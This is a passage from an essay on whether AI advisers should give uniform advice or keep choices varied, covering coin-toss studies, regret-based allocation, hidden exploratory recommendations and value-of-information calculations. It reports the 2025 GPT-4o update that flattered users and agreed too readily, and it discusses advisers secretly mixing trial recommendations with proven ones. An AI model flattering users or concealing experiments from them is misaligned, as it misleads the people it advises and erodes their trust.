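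Users might also object to the experiment itself. In 2019 Michelle Meyer and co-authors published 16 studies in which people judged imaginary experiments. In one, a hospital director considers reminding doctors of safety precautions by printing them on the doctors' badges or on a poster. People often accepted either policy for every patient, but objected to assigning patients at random to find out which worked better. By that reasoning, giving everyone an untested recommendation is more acceptable than giving it to half of them, although it exposes twice as many people to the same risk.

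The dislike may be weaker among people who can volunteer. Levitt recorded roughly 23,500 coin tosses in about a year, and many concerned decisions far more personal than a hospital poster.

### Leaving balanced choices to chance

Levitt's volunteers chose their question from a list that included whether to quit a job, end a relationship, have a child or dye their hair, and then tossed the coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later, and analysed 22,511 tosses.

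Many volunteers followed the coin toss. Two months later, those who had tossed heads were 24.9 percentage points more likely to report a change than those who had tossed tails. For decisions outside raters had judged important, the gap was 11.1 points. The coin therefore played the same role as the lava on the Westman Islands, and Levitt used the same calculation. The table shows his results alongside a direct comparison between people who changed and people who did not. Happiness is on a ten-point scale, with standard errors in brackets.

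| Decisions and time since the toss | Direct comparison | Effect of changing, estimated from the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Important, two months | +0.78 (0.07) | +0.55 (0.50) |
| Important, six months | +1.01 (0.08) | +2.15 (0.65) |
| Less important, two months | +0.21 (0.05) | −0.07 (0.12) |
| Less important, six months | +0.19 (0.06) | −0.08 (0.19) |

For important decisions, people who made a change because of the coin toss were much happier six months later. Economic theory predicts that when someone is truly torn between two options, both should turn out about equally well on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes. If everyone in doubt had asked an adviser that was just as cautious, nearly all of them would have made no change, and the mistake would have been much harder to find.

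The effect of a choice is hard to estimate when advice changes few people's choices, as the results for single questions show. For the question "Should I move?", heads raised the share who had moved two months later by only 0.4 percentage points. Dividing by such a small number gave an estimated gain of 56 points on the ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451.

The volunteers were also far from typical. Most came through the Freakonomics podcast, blog and related media, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Many did not answer the later surveys, and those who obeyed the coin were more likely to answer. Levitt (2016), in the working paper of *Heads or Tails*, checked this by surveying friends some volunteers had named. Among volunteers who had obeyed the coin according to their friends, about 86 per cent had answered the two-month survey, compared with about 80 per cent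 of those who had disobeyed. Levitt therefore thinks the study overstates how many people followed the coin, but sees less reason to expect a large error in the effect on happiness.

All the volunteers gave informed consent, but Levitt deliberately made the exact purpose of the study hard to guess. He told them that they would help researchers understand decision-making, and he mixed unrelated questions into the surveys. If they had known that he was testing whether change makes people happier, some might have answered to suit the theory. The concealment was mild, since everyone knew that the advice came from a coin toss.

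An AI adviser could do the same openly. When a user is torn and the evidence is balanced, it could say so and offer to toss a coin. As far as anyone could tell beforehand, users who accepted would lose little on average. Medicine has a similar standard. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, explains that medical ethics permits randomised trials only under clinical equipoise, when existing knowledge doesn't show that one treatment is better.

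Under this standard, the most damaging errors may go untested because experts feel sure of the advice. Doctors who recommended laying babies on their fronts in the 1970s did not think the evidence was balanced, so they would have had no reason to assign sleeping positions at random. Differences in what people do can create the necessary doubt, as the comparison between London and Tel Aviv did before the LEAP trial. If everyone had already followed the same advice, researchers might have had neither a comparison group nor a reason to ask for a trial.

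### Dividing people between the options

Manski's proposal goes further, because it divides people between options even when a planner leans towards one. He illustrates it with an imaginary disease that kills everyone who goes untreated. Exactly one of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save either the whole population or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the population, half will survive. The agency will also learn which treatment works, and can give it to anyone who falls ill later.

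To decide how many people should receive each option, Manski uses regret, which is the welfare a planner loses by not choosing the best option. Suppose a familiar option has an average value of *a* per person. A new option has an average value somewhere between *L* and *U*, where *L* is below *a* and *U* is above it. The planner gives the new option to a share *d* of the population.

1. If the new option turns out to be worth U, the people who kept the familiar one have missed out. The regret is (1 − d)(U − a).
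2. If it turns out to be worth L, the people who received it have lost. The regret is d(a − L).
3. Raising d makes the first regret smaller and the second larger, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal.
4. Setting them equal gives d = (U − a)/(U − L).

With a = 0.6, L = 0.5 and U = 0.8, the share is 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds.

| Share given the new option | Regret if it is worth 0.8 | Regret if it is worth 0.5 | Largest regret |
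|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| One-third | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Two-thirds | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Other reasonable rules give different answers. A planner who cares only about the worst case would give nobody the new option, because its lowest possible value, 0.5, is less than 0.6. A planner who thinks every value from 0.5 to 0.8 is equally likely expects 0.65 and would give it to everybody. Manski's rule always divides the population when it is unclear which option is better, but a planner first has to accept his way of weighing mistakes.

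The planner can apply the formula again whenever new results arrive. In Manski's example, a school district considers adding a summer programme before high school, and measures how many of the four high school grades each student completes on time. Students without the programme complete 2.7 on average. The average with the programme is unknown, so at first it could be anything from 0 to 4.

| Years of results from the first students | Possible average with the programme | Share of the next year group to receive it |
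|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

Manski points out that no year group has to make a sacrifice for later ones, because the planner treats each as well as the rule allows given what is known at the time. In his scheme, results also arrive every year, whereas the effect of advice given at 25 on wellbeing at 55 takes thirty years to observe. If 25-year-olds who keep to the familiar option will average 7 out of 10 at 55, and nobody knows anything about the alternative, a planner using the formula would recommend the alternative to 30 per cent of them. The planner would keep recommending it to the same share for thirty years unless earlier signs narrowed the range of its possible results.

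That is far more people than a planner needs to learn. Manski notes that in trials for American drug approval, typically only two or three thousand people receive the new drug, even when millions of patients might use it. His larger shares also limit how many people suffer if either option turns out badly, a protection that a 2 per cent holdout group hardly provides.

One objection is that similar people deserve the same treatment. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of receiving each option, even if they end up with different ones. Societies already accept this for random tax audits, jury service and military draft lotteries. He grants that a society may sometimes insist on equal treatment anyway. A user who asks for the best advice might also object to getting only the same chance of it as everyone else.

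Dividing people also teaches little if what some of them do affects everyone else. Manski's example is carbon emissions. Governments could apply different rules to different households, but all of them share one climate. Career advice has a milder version of the problem, since extra computer science graduates may lower other programmers' pay.

An AI adviser can recommend an option but cannot assign it. Manski uses an American trial of preschool teaching to show how much this can matter. In the trial, 67 per cent of the children who attended preschool later graduated from high school, compared with 49 per cent of those who did not. If parents could choose whether to send their children, these results would be compatible with any graduation rate from 16 to 100 per cent, not just those between 49 and 67. In the extreme case, 16 per cent of children would graduate either way, 51 per cent only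 with preschool and 33 per cent only without it. The graduation rate would then be 100 per cent if every family made the right choice for its child, and 16 per cent if every family made the wrong one.

Randomising the advice itself avoids this problem. People can still ignore the advice, as they could outside the experiment, so the results show its effect in practice.

### Recommending options that the adviser is only trying out

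In the designs described so far, people might refuse to try an option that looks worse. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies how an adviser can persuade them without paying or forcing them. The adviser mixes recommendations to try untested options with recommendations of options it has already found to be good, so people can't tell which kind they have received.

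Suppose that a share q of the recommendations to choose an unfamiliar option are proven, and that following one of these brings an average gain of g over the familiar option. The rest are trials, with an expected loss of l. Someone who cannot tell them apart does at least as well by obeying if

qg ≥ (1 − q)l.

With g = 0.4 and l = 0.1, q must be at least 0.1/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.2, so the adviser can make up to four trial recommendations for each proven one. At that limit, following the recommendations leaves people no better or worse off on average.

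Fewer people would try the untested option if the adviser told them everything. In an example from Kremer and colleagues, the first option is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 5, and the second anything from −5 to 5. Their averages are 2 and 0, so the first person picks the first option and discovers its value. If the adviser publishes that value, the second person tries the second option only if the first was worth less than 0, a one-in-six chance.

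Suppose the adviser instead keeps the first option's value secret and recommends the second option whenever that value is 1 or less. Someone who gets this recommendation knows only that the first option is worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. That is no better than the second option's average, so they have no reason to disobey. This doubles the chance that the second option gets tried, to one in three. Later people will follow riskier recommendations, because the adviser may by then know that the second option is better. Kremer and colleagues prove that only a limited number of people ever have to try the option that looks worse, however many use the adviser afterwards.

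The navigation app Waze already does something like this. According to Kremer and colleagues, one of its co-founders acknowledged that it sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. The driver may lose a few minutes, but later drivers benefit from what Waze learns. Waze has to do this sparingly, or drivers will stop trusting it. In *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (2018), Yeon-Koo Che and Johannes Hörner studied how often such an adviser should recommend a new product. They concluded that it should make few unproven recommendations at first, when users know that it can't have learned much, then gradually make more, and stop if the results are discouraging.

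Advice about long-run wellbeing lacks this supply of proven recommendations. If a choice takes thirty years to turn out well or badly, q is zero for all that time, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ l. People will then follow the advice only if they expect to lose nothing by a trial, as when they are torn between two options. So for slow outcomes, this design at first has little advantage over an open coin toss.

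The concealment is also more serious than Levitt's. Kremer and colleagues assume that people know the adviser's policy, so a company could announce that some of its recommendations are trials. But it could not tell a user which ones, or publish its results as they came in, without weakening her reason to follow the recommendations. A navigation app can probably justify this secrecy for a detour, but it would be much harder to justify to someone who had left her home town because of such a recommendation.

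Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger doubt that machines could replace people's own experiments even if the public tolerated such trials. In Skeptic, they argue that people usually face far too many possible decisions for a machine to try them at random. People usually imagine how an idea might turn out and try it if it seems promising, rather than experimenting at random. Because they imagine different things, they try different things. A machine could also use a model to narrow its options, but whatever it tried would reflect the limits of that one model.

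Chance is probably a poor way to discover new ways of living. An adviser that chose at random between its existing recommendations would not have come up with the idea of feeding babies peanut snacks. But chance is better than human judgement at testing an existing idea, as the hormone trial showed. An adviser could look for promising alternatives in what its dissenters and holdout group do, then choose at random which of them to recommend to each person.

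### Choosing the outcome and keeping the records

A randomised experiment can still mislead a company that measures the wrong outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which most ChatGPT users then had, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that it had tested the new version on a small number of users before the release and that they had seemed to like it. The test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results.

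Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this kind of failure is predictable. Developers train chatbots partly on which of two answers people prefer, and then test them in a similar way. This works for code, which either runs or doesn't. But when someone asks about a relationship or a hard decision, the answer she wants to hear may not be the one that will serve her best, and a rating at the end of the conversation captures only what she wanted to hear. Harm that builds over weeks, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, may not show in any single conversation.

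They want companies to offer at least one version that is trained and tested for long-term wellbeing, using later measures such as regret or progress towards a person's goals. Users would choose this version themselves, and people who ask a chatbot to challenge them are probably unusual, so comparing them with everyone else would reveal little about whether it worked. A company could solve this by inviting a randomly chosen group of users to try it and later comparing everyone it invited with everyone it did not.

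Even later measurements can come too early to show an effect. Levitt found no clear effect on happiness after two months, but a large one after six. Manski describes the same difficulty in medicine, where researchers may judge a heart drug by its effect on cholesterol because heart attacks take too long to appear. A company that gives advice about where to live could ask people about loneliness or regret every few years, but it would still have to follow some of them for decades to learn whether early answers predicted later ones.

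The company usually controls all the evidence in the meantime. It knows who received which advice, it chooses what to measure, and it can keep an embarrassing result to itself. Some companies do share their evidence. Akbulut and colleagues registered their plan publicly before the experiment and published the results, and Mezzi gave Baldinger its data. But a company that withholds advice from 20,000 people has no incentive to share the results if it suspects that those people are better off without the advice.

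An independent body could hold a copy of the random assignments, the exact wording of the advice and the dates. With users' permission, it could also link these to tax or health records, so that researchers could finish the study even if the company closed. Participants would need the right to withdraw their data, as they had in the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues. If people who regretted following the advice were more likely to withdraw, the remaining data would overstate how happy followers were, so the researchers would have to report how many people withdrew from each group.

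## Deciding when uniform guidance is worth the lost information

A company that withholds good advice from 20,000 people leaves some of them worse off so that others can learn. This is sometimes worth doing, but when it isn't, the company should give everyone the same advice.

### The case for giving everyone the same advice

Much natural variation consists of avoidable mistakes. Some patients get the worse of two treatments because of their doctor's habits, and some defendants go to jail because a strict judge was working that day. An adviser that prevented these mistakes would make research harder, but the patients and defendants would be better off.

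People also have no duty to accept a worse life so that society has a comparison case. If the woman with the job offer asks a friend who knows that moving would be better for her, the friend should say so, even if too few people are staying in fishing towns. Doctors have a similar duty to treat each patient as well as possible, and *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) notes that exploration conflicts with it.

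Good advice also helps people now, including those who would otherwise get none. Blumberg (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of Americans have worked with a human financial adviser, while more than half have asked an AI model about money.

AI advice also compares well with free advice from strangers. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit. A group of 161 teachers, counsellors, coaches and personnel staff compared the top-voted reply and another popular reply with answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without being told which was which. They preferred the AI answers, and by a wider margin when they considered the benefit over several months.

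However, the raters judged only the answers, and nobody tracked what happened to people who acted on them. A panel of paediatricians in 1970 might have rated highly a pamphlet that told parents to lay babies on their fronts. The same problem affects safety checks. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the AI Security Institute trial described earlier, found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09 per cent of the chatbot's messages. But licensed professionals had set the standard for harm, so advice that repeated their professions' mistakes would have passed.

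Researchers who follow people over time have found modest benefits so far. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, found that an AI wellbeing app improved students' positive feelings but made no difference to depression, anxiety or anger. Luettgau and colleagues found that advice from AI had no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. The case for uniform guidance therefore rests mainly on advice that is well supported by other evidence, whoever gives it.

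### What a correction is worth

Health economists use a value-of-information calculation to weigh the benefits of acting now against those of knowing more. It compares how much the evidence would improve future decisions, on average, with what people lose while researchers gather it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people a year face the same choice for 20 years. The advised option has a 90 per cent chance of being 0.1 points better than the alternative on the wellbeing scale from 0 to 10, and a 10 per cent chance of being 0.3 points worse. The adviser can calculate the value of an experiment as follows, counting a one-point gain for one person as one point.

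1. On average, the advised option is better by 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.06. Recommending it is therefore right on present evidence.
2. In the first year, the adviser gives 10,000 randomly chosen people the alternative instead. They lose 0.06 each on average, or 600 points in total.
3. After ten years, the results show which option is better. If the advice was right, nothing changes. If it was wrong, the adviser reverses it, and the ten million people who choose in the remaining ten years gain 0.3 each, or 3 million points.
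4. The chance that the advice is wrong is 10 per cent, so the expected gain is 300,000 points.

The gain is 500 times the loss because 1 per cent of one year's users lose out, while everyone who chooses in the last ten years can benefit.

*A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* gives a general formula that counts outcomes both during a study and after it. For this example, leaving out the expense of running the study, the experiment is worthwhile if

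phN(T − t) > n[(1 − p)g − ph].

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, h the harm if it is wrong and g the gain if it is right. N people choose each year for T years, n people try the alternative, and the result arrives after t years.

The 300,000 points are an upper limit because real studies leave some doubt. *Value of information*, an analysis of a trial in older patients, makes this point about any calculation that assumes perfect information. In this example, the experiment could come close to the limit if people follow the advice. With a standard deviation of 2, the comparison has a standard error of 0.02, and the two possible effects are 0.4 apart. If the advice changes only a fifth of people's choices, the difference shrinks to 0.08, which is still four standard errors. The experiment's gains and losses both fall by four-fifths, so the ratio between them stays the same.

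With the same numbers, if 30 per cent of people chose the alternative every year without any experiment, they would lose 18,000 points a year, or 180,000 by the time the result arrived. Researchers would also have to deal with confounding. Recommending the better-looking option to nearly everyone and keeping a small random holdout group would therefore produce a result with a much smaller loss than leaving people to differ, provided that someone runs the experiment and publishes it. The 18,000 figure is probably too high, though, because the alternative suits some of the people who choose it.

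### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected gain from correcting the advice | Expected cost of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 600 |
| The result arrives after 1 year | 570,000 | 600 |
| The result arrives after 20 years | 0 | 600 |
| 20,000 people a year face the choice | 6,000 | 600 |
| Other evidence would expose the error after 15 years anyway | 150,000 | 600 |
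| Each year there is a 20% chance that the advice changes for other reasons | about 14,000 | 600 |
| The chance that the advice is wrong is 1 in 10,000 | 300 | about 1,000 |

In this example, a result that arrives after 20 years helps nobody only because the example ends there. If people kept facing the same choice for another 20 years, the result would be worth 600,000 points. Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008) point out in *The Half-Life of Truth* that any such cut-off is a crude stand-in for future changes in technology, prices and evidence. They recommend modelling those changes directly but acknowledge that this is difficult.

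Medicines change slowly enough to make long studies worthwhile. *Historical Lifetimes of Drugs in England* estimates that half of drugs stay in use for at least 46 years. Developers replace AI models far more often, so an AI adviser may no longer give the tested advice by the time the study ends. *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* describes the same problem with fast-moving medical technologies, which can be outdated before a trial ends.

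How much an update matters depends on what the experiment tested. Evidence on whether moving at 25 is a good idea would be useful for any later model, and for parents, while evidence on whether people like one chatbot's manner stops being useful when that chatbot is replaced. A company that wants lasting knowledge should therefore randomise the recommendation and not just the version of the model. It also shouldn't assume that updates correct errors by themselves, since raters in Kumar and colleagues' study scored GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on almost every measure.

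When the evidence is strong enough, an experiment is not worth running. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model with two thresholds. A decision-maker should adopt a technology if its expected benefit is above the upper threshold, reject it if it is below the lower one, and gather information in between. In the invented example, the experiment stops being worthwhile once the chance of error falls below about 1 in 3,000, and little advice about how to live deserves that much confidence.

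But the adviser has to estimate that chance, and the estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. An adviser that is wrong about an option may also be wrong about how sure it should be, as the doctors who recommended front sleeping probably were. Anyone judging the calculation should check how often advice with similar support has turned out to be wrong.

### When to keep choices varied

The table shows that there is more reason to keep some variation when the evidence is weak or when there are many users. Three other conditions also matter, and each has a complication.

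Natural variation is harder to replace with a later experiment when outcomes are slow. Suppose a doctor notices a worrying sign in year 8. If the harm appears within weeks, the adviser can start an experiment then and correct the advice that same year. If the harm takes ten years to appear and everyone has followed the advice, an experiment started in year 8 would not produce a result until year 18. If some people had chosen the alternative from the beginning, the result would be available in year 10. If the advice is wrong, the eight-year delay would lose 2.4 million points. This reason to preserve variation is weaker when the outcome is so slow that the advice will be obsolete before anyone can use the result.

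Variation is also valuable when the same advice helps some people and harms others. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* (Krebs, Bubela and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical drug that cures 88 per cent of one half of patients and 42 per cent of the other half. Its average of 65 per cent is higher than the standard treatment's 55 per cent. But if the standard treatment works equally well in both halves, the second half would do better on it than on the new drug. To find out which patients belong to which half, researchers need patients of both kinds on both treatments. They can then give each kind its own uniform advice.

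The last condition is that the choice is hard to reverse. Someone who cannot return to the fishing town after a bad year may lose thirty years instead of one, and correcting the guidance later would not help her. Society may also lose the alternative. If nobody studied a subject for twenty years, universities would close the departments that taught it.

But when choices are irreversible, learning also means giving up more. In the main version of their example, Krebs and colleagues consider withholding the new drug for two years from everyone except 100 patients in a trial. About 500 patients a year need treatment. They estimate that patients would lose 127.4 years of healthy life from the delay and gain 435.5 from better decisions over the next ten years, so waiting is worthwhile.

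Their estimate counts only health lost during the two years, which assumes that patients on the standard treatment could catch up afterwards. If a missed cure were permanent, the 900 patients who received the standard treatment would lose about 0.88 years each on average, or nearly 800 years in total, and waiting would do more harm than good. When choices are irreversible, it is therefore better for a few people to try the alternative than for everyone to wait.

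*Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) sets out four decisions a health service can make about a new treatment. Each has a counterpart for advice.

| Decision about a treatment | Counterpart for advice | When it is likely to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Recommend the option to everyone | More evidence would not be worth its cost |
| Approve with research | Recommend it to nearly everyone and keep a holdout group | The option looks good, and researchers can still study it while most people choose it |
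| Only in research | Recommend it only within a study | Widespread use would be hard to undo or would prevent the study |
| Reject | Don't recommend it | It looks harmful, and a study would not be worth its cost |

On this view, an option that looks better on present evidence may not be ready for everyone. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* gives reasons for waiting that resemble the worry about uniform guidance: changing clinical habits back takes time and effort, and approval can make it harder to collect more data.

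A promise to recommend now and study later may also not be kept. Claxton and colleagues found that NICE, which decides which treatments England's health service should provide, had no credible way to enforce such promises. It seemed unethical to withdraw a treatment from patients merely because its manufacturer had not done the research, and a threat to do so did not seem credible. Users would have even less power to make an AI company keep its promise.

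### Smoking, index funds and fields of study

The five conditions lead to different answers for three common pieces of advice.

| | Don't smoke | Buy an index fund | Study computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Overwhelming | Good for most long-term savers | Weak for any particular student |
| Time until the outcome | Decades | Decades, but past returns are public | Decades |
| People affected | Nearly everyone | Most savers | Millions of students a year |
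| Differences between people | Smoking harms people of every kind | Depends on debts and when they need the money | Large |
| Ease of reversing the choice | Easy to start later, hard to quit | Easy, though selling may incur tax | Hard after a few years |
| Best policy | The same advice for everyone | The same advice for most, with study of the exceptions | Varied advice |

Uniform advice against smoking is worth the lost variation because the chance that smoking is good for people is far below any sensible threshold, and anyone assigned to smoke would lose much more than 0.1 points. This holds even though smoking meets some of the conditions for keeping variation, since its harms are slow and affect huge numbers of people. Epidemiologists established the harm by comparing smokers with non-smokers when there were plenty of both, and society doesn't need people to keep smoking to retain that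 knowledge. How best to quit is less settled, so an adviser could tell everyone to stop smoking and still vary the method it suggests.

Advising everyone to buy index funds loses little information about returns, because the prices of other shares stay public. Estimated gains to investors who used an AI assistant also give the advice early support. But price records don't show how people behave, such as whether they panic and sell in a crash, and researchers can learn that only by comparing investors. The advice may also be wrong for someone with expensive debts. Blumberg reports that people with less financial knowledge wrote prompts that led to advice with lower wealth returns, so similar recommendations may still serve some groups badly.

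If nearly everyone bought index funds, fewer investors would research individual companies, and share prices might become less accurate. Comparing a holdout group with other investors would not reveal this, because both groups would trade at the same prices.

Choosing a field of study meets all five conditions. The 90 per cent of answers that named computer science in Collier's test were not based on trials, and no one yet knows how today's students will fare at 55. Students differ in talent and interests, and few can afford a second degree. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people were less likely to follow advice about careers than about health, but 65 per cent still said they had followed it. Younger people followed advice more often than older people.

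An adviser should therefore help a student compare several subjects, and could choose at random if the student is torn between two. Evidence about which subject is best may be out of date by the time researchers have it, because a programming career that began in 1996 is a poor guide to one that starts in 2030. Even then, varied advice would protect students from all making the same mistake.

### Who should try the alternative

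Suppose two groups need to find out whether the same untested option is any good, and it turns out to be bad. In each trial, a member of group A loses 0.1 points or a member of group B loses 0.3. Either group would need 1,000 trials to learn this alone, but if they share results, 1,000 trials in total are enough for both.

| Who does the trials | Group A loses | Group B loses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
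| Each group learns alone | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Group A does them all | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Each group does half | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The plan with the smallest total loss gives all the trials to group A, which gains nothing from cooperating, while group B learns from the trials without running any. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, prove that methods designed to minimise total loss behave this way under broad conditions. They warn that such methods will exploit the most disadvantaged groups when possible. For example, an AI adviser that measured losses in earnings might experiment mostly on people with low pay, because they have fewer dollars to lose.

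Baek and Farias propose an alternative from bargaining theory. Their method chooses the plan that maximizes the product of the groups' savings, where a group's saving is how much less it loses than it would have by learning alone. If group A does x of the 1,000 trials, it saves 0.1(1,000 − x) points and group B saves 0.3x. The product is largest when x is 500, so each group does half. In this invented example, the equal split doubles the smallest possible total loss. When Baek and Farias tested their method on data about doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, it balanced the savings across race and age groups with only a small increase in total loss.

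Sparing a group from all experiments can also be unfair. If its members respond differently from everyone else, they will keep receiving advice that nobody has tested on people like them. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* similarly argues that insisting every patient get the treatment that looks best slows learning and can cause other kinds of unfairness.

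The number of people who have to try the alternative grows more slowly than the number who benefit. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) show in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* that the best trial size rises roughly with the square root of the population. In one of their examples, the formula gives 10 patients for a population of 100, and it would give 1,000 for a population of a million. In small populations, a trial may not be worthwhile. In an example from *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, the best trial size is zero when the population is below about 3,000 patients.

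Stopping a study once the answer is clear spares more people. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* calculates that one completed trial could have stopped with 42 per cent fewer participants. Stopping early helps less with advice about long-run wellbeing, because everyone in the study will have made their choice well before the first results arrive.

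With such small numbers, volunteers who are torn between the options might be enough. But Krebs and colleagues note that recruiting for a trial becomes difficult once a treatment is widely available, and people who trust their adviser may see no reason to try anything else. Companies could pay volunteers, but payment appeals most to people who need money, so the burden would shift back onto the poor.

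Volunteers also can't show how the advice affects people who would never volunteer. Cautious 25-year-olds, for example, may never let chance decide whether they move, so to advise them, researchers would still need some of them to move and others to stay for their own reasons.
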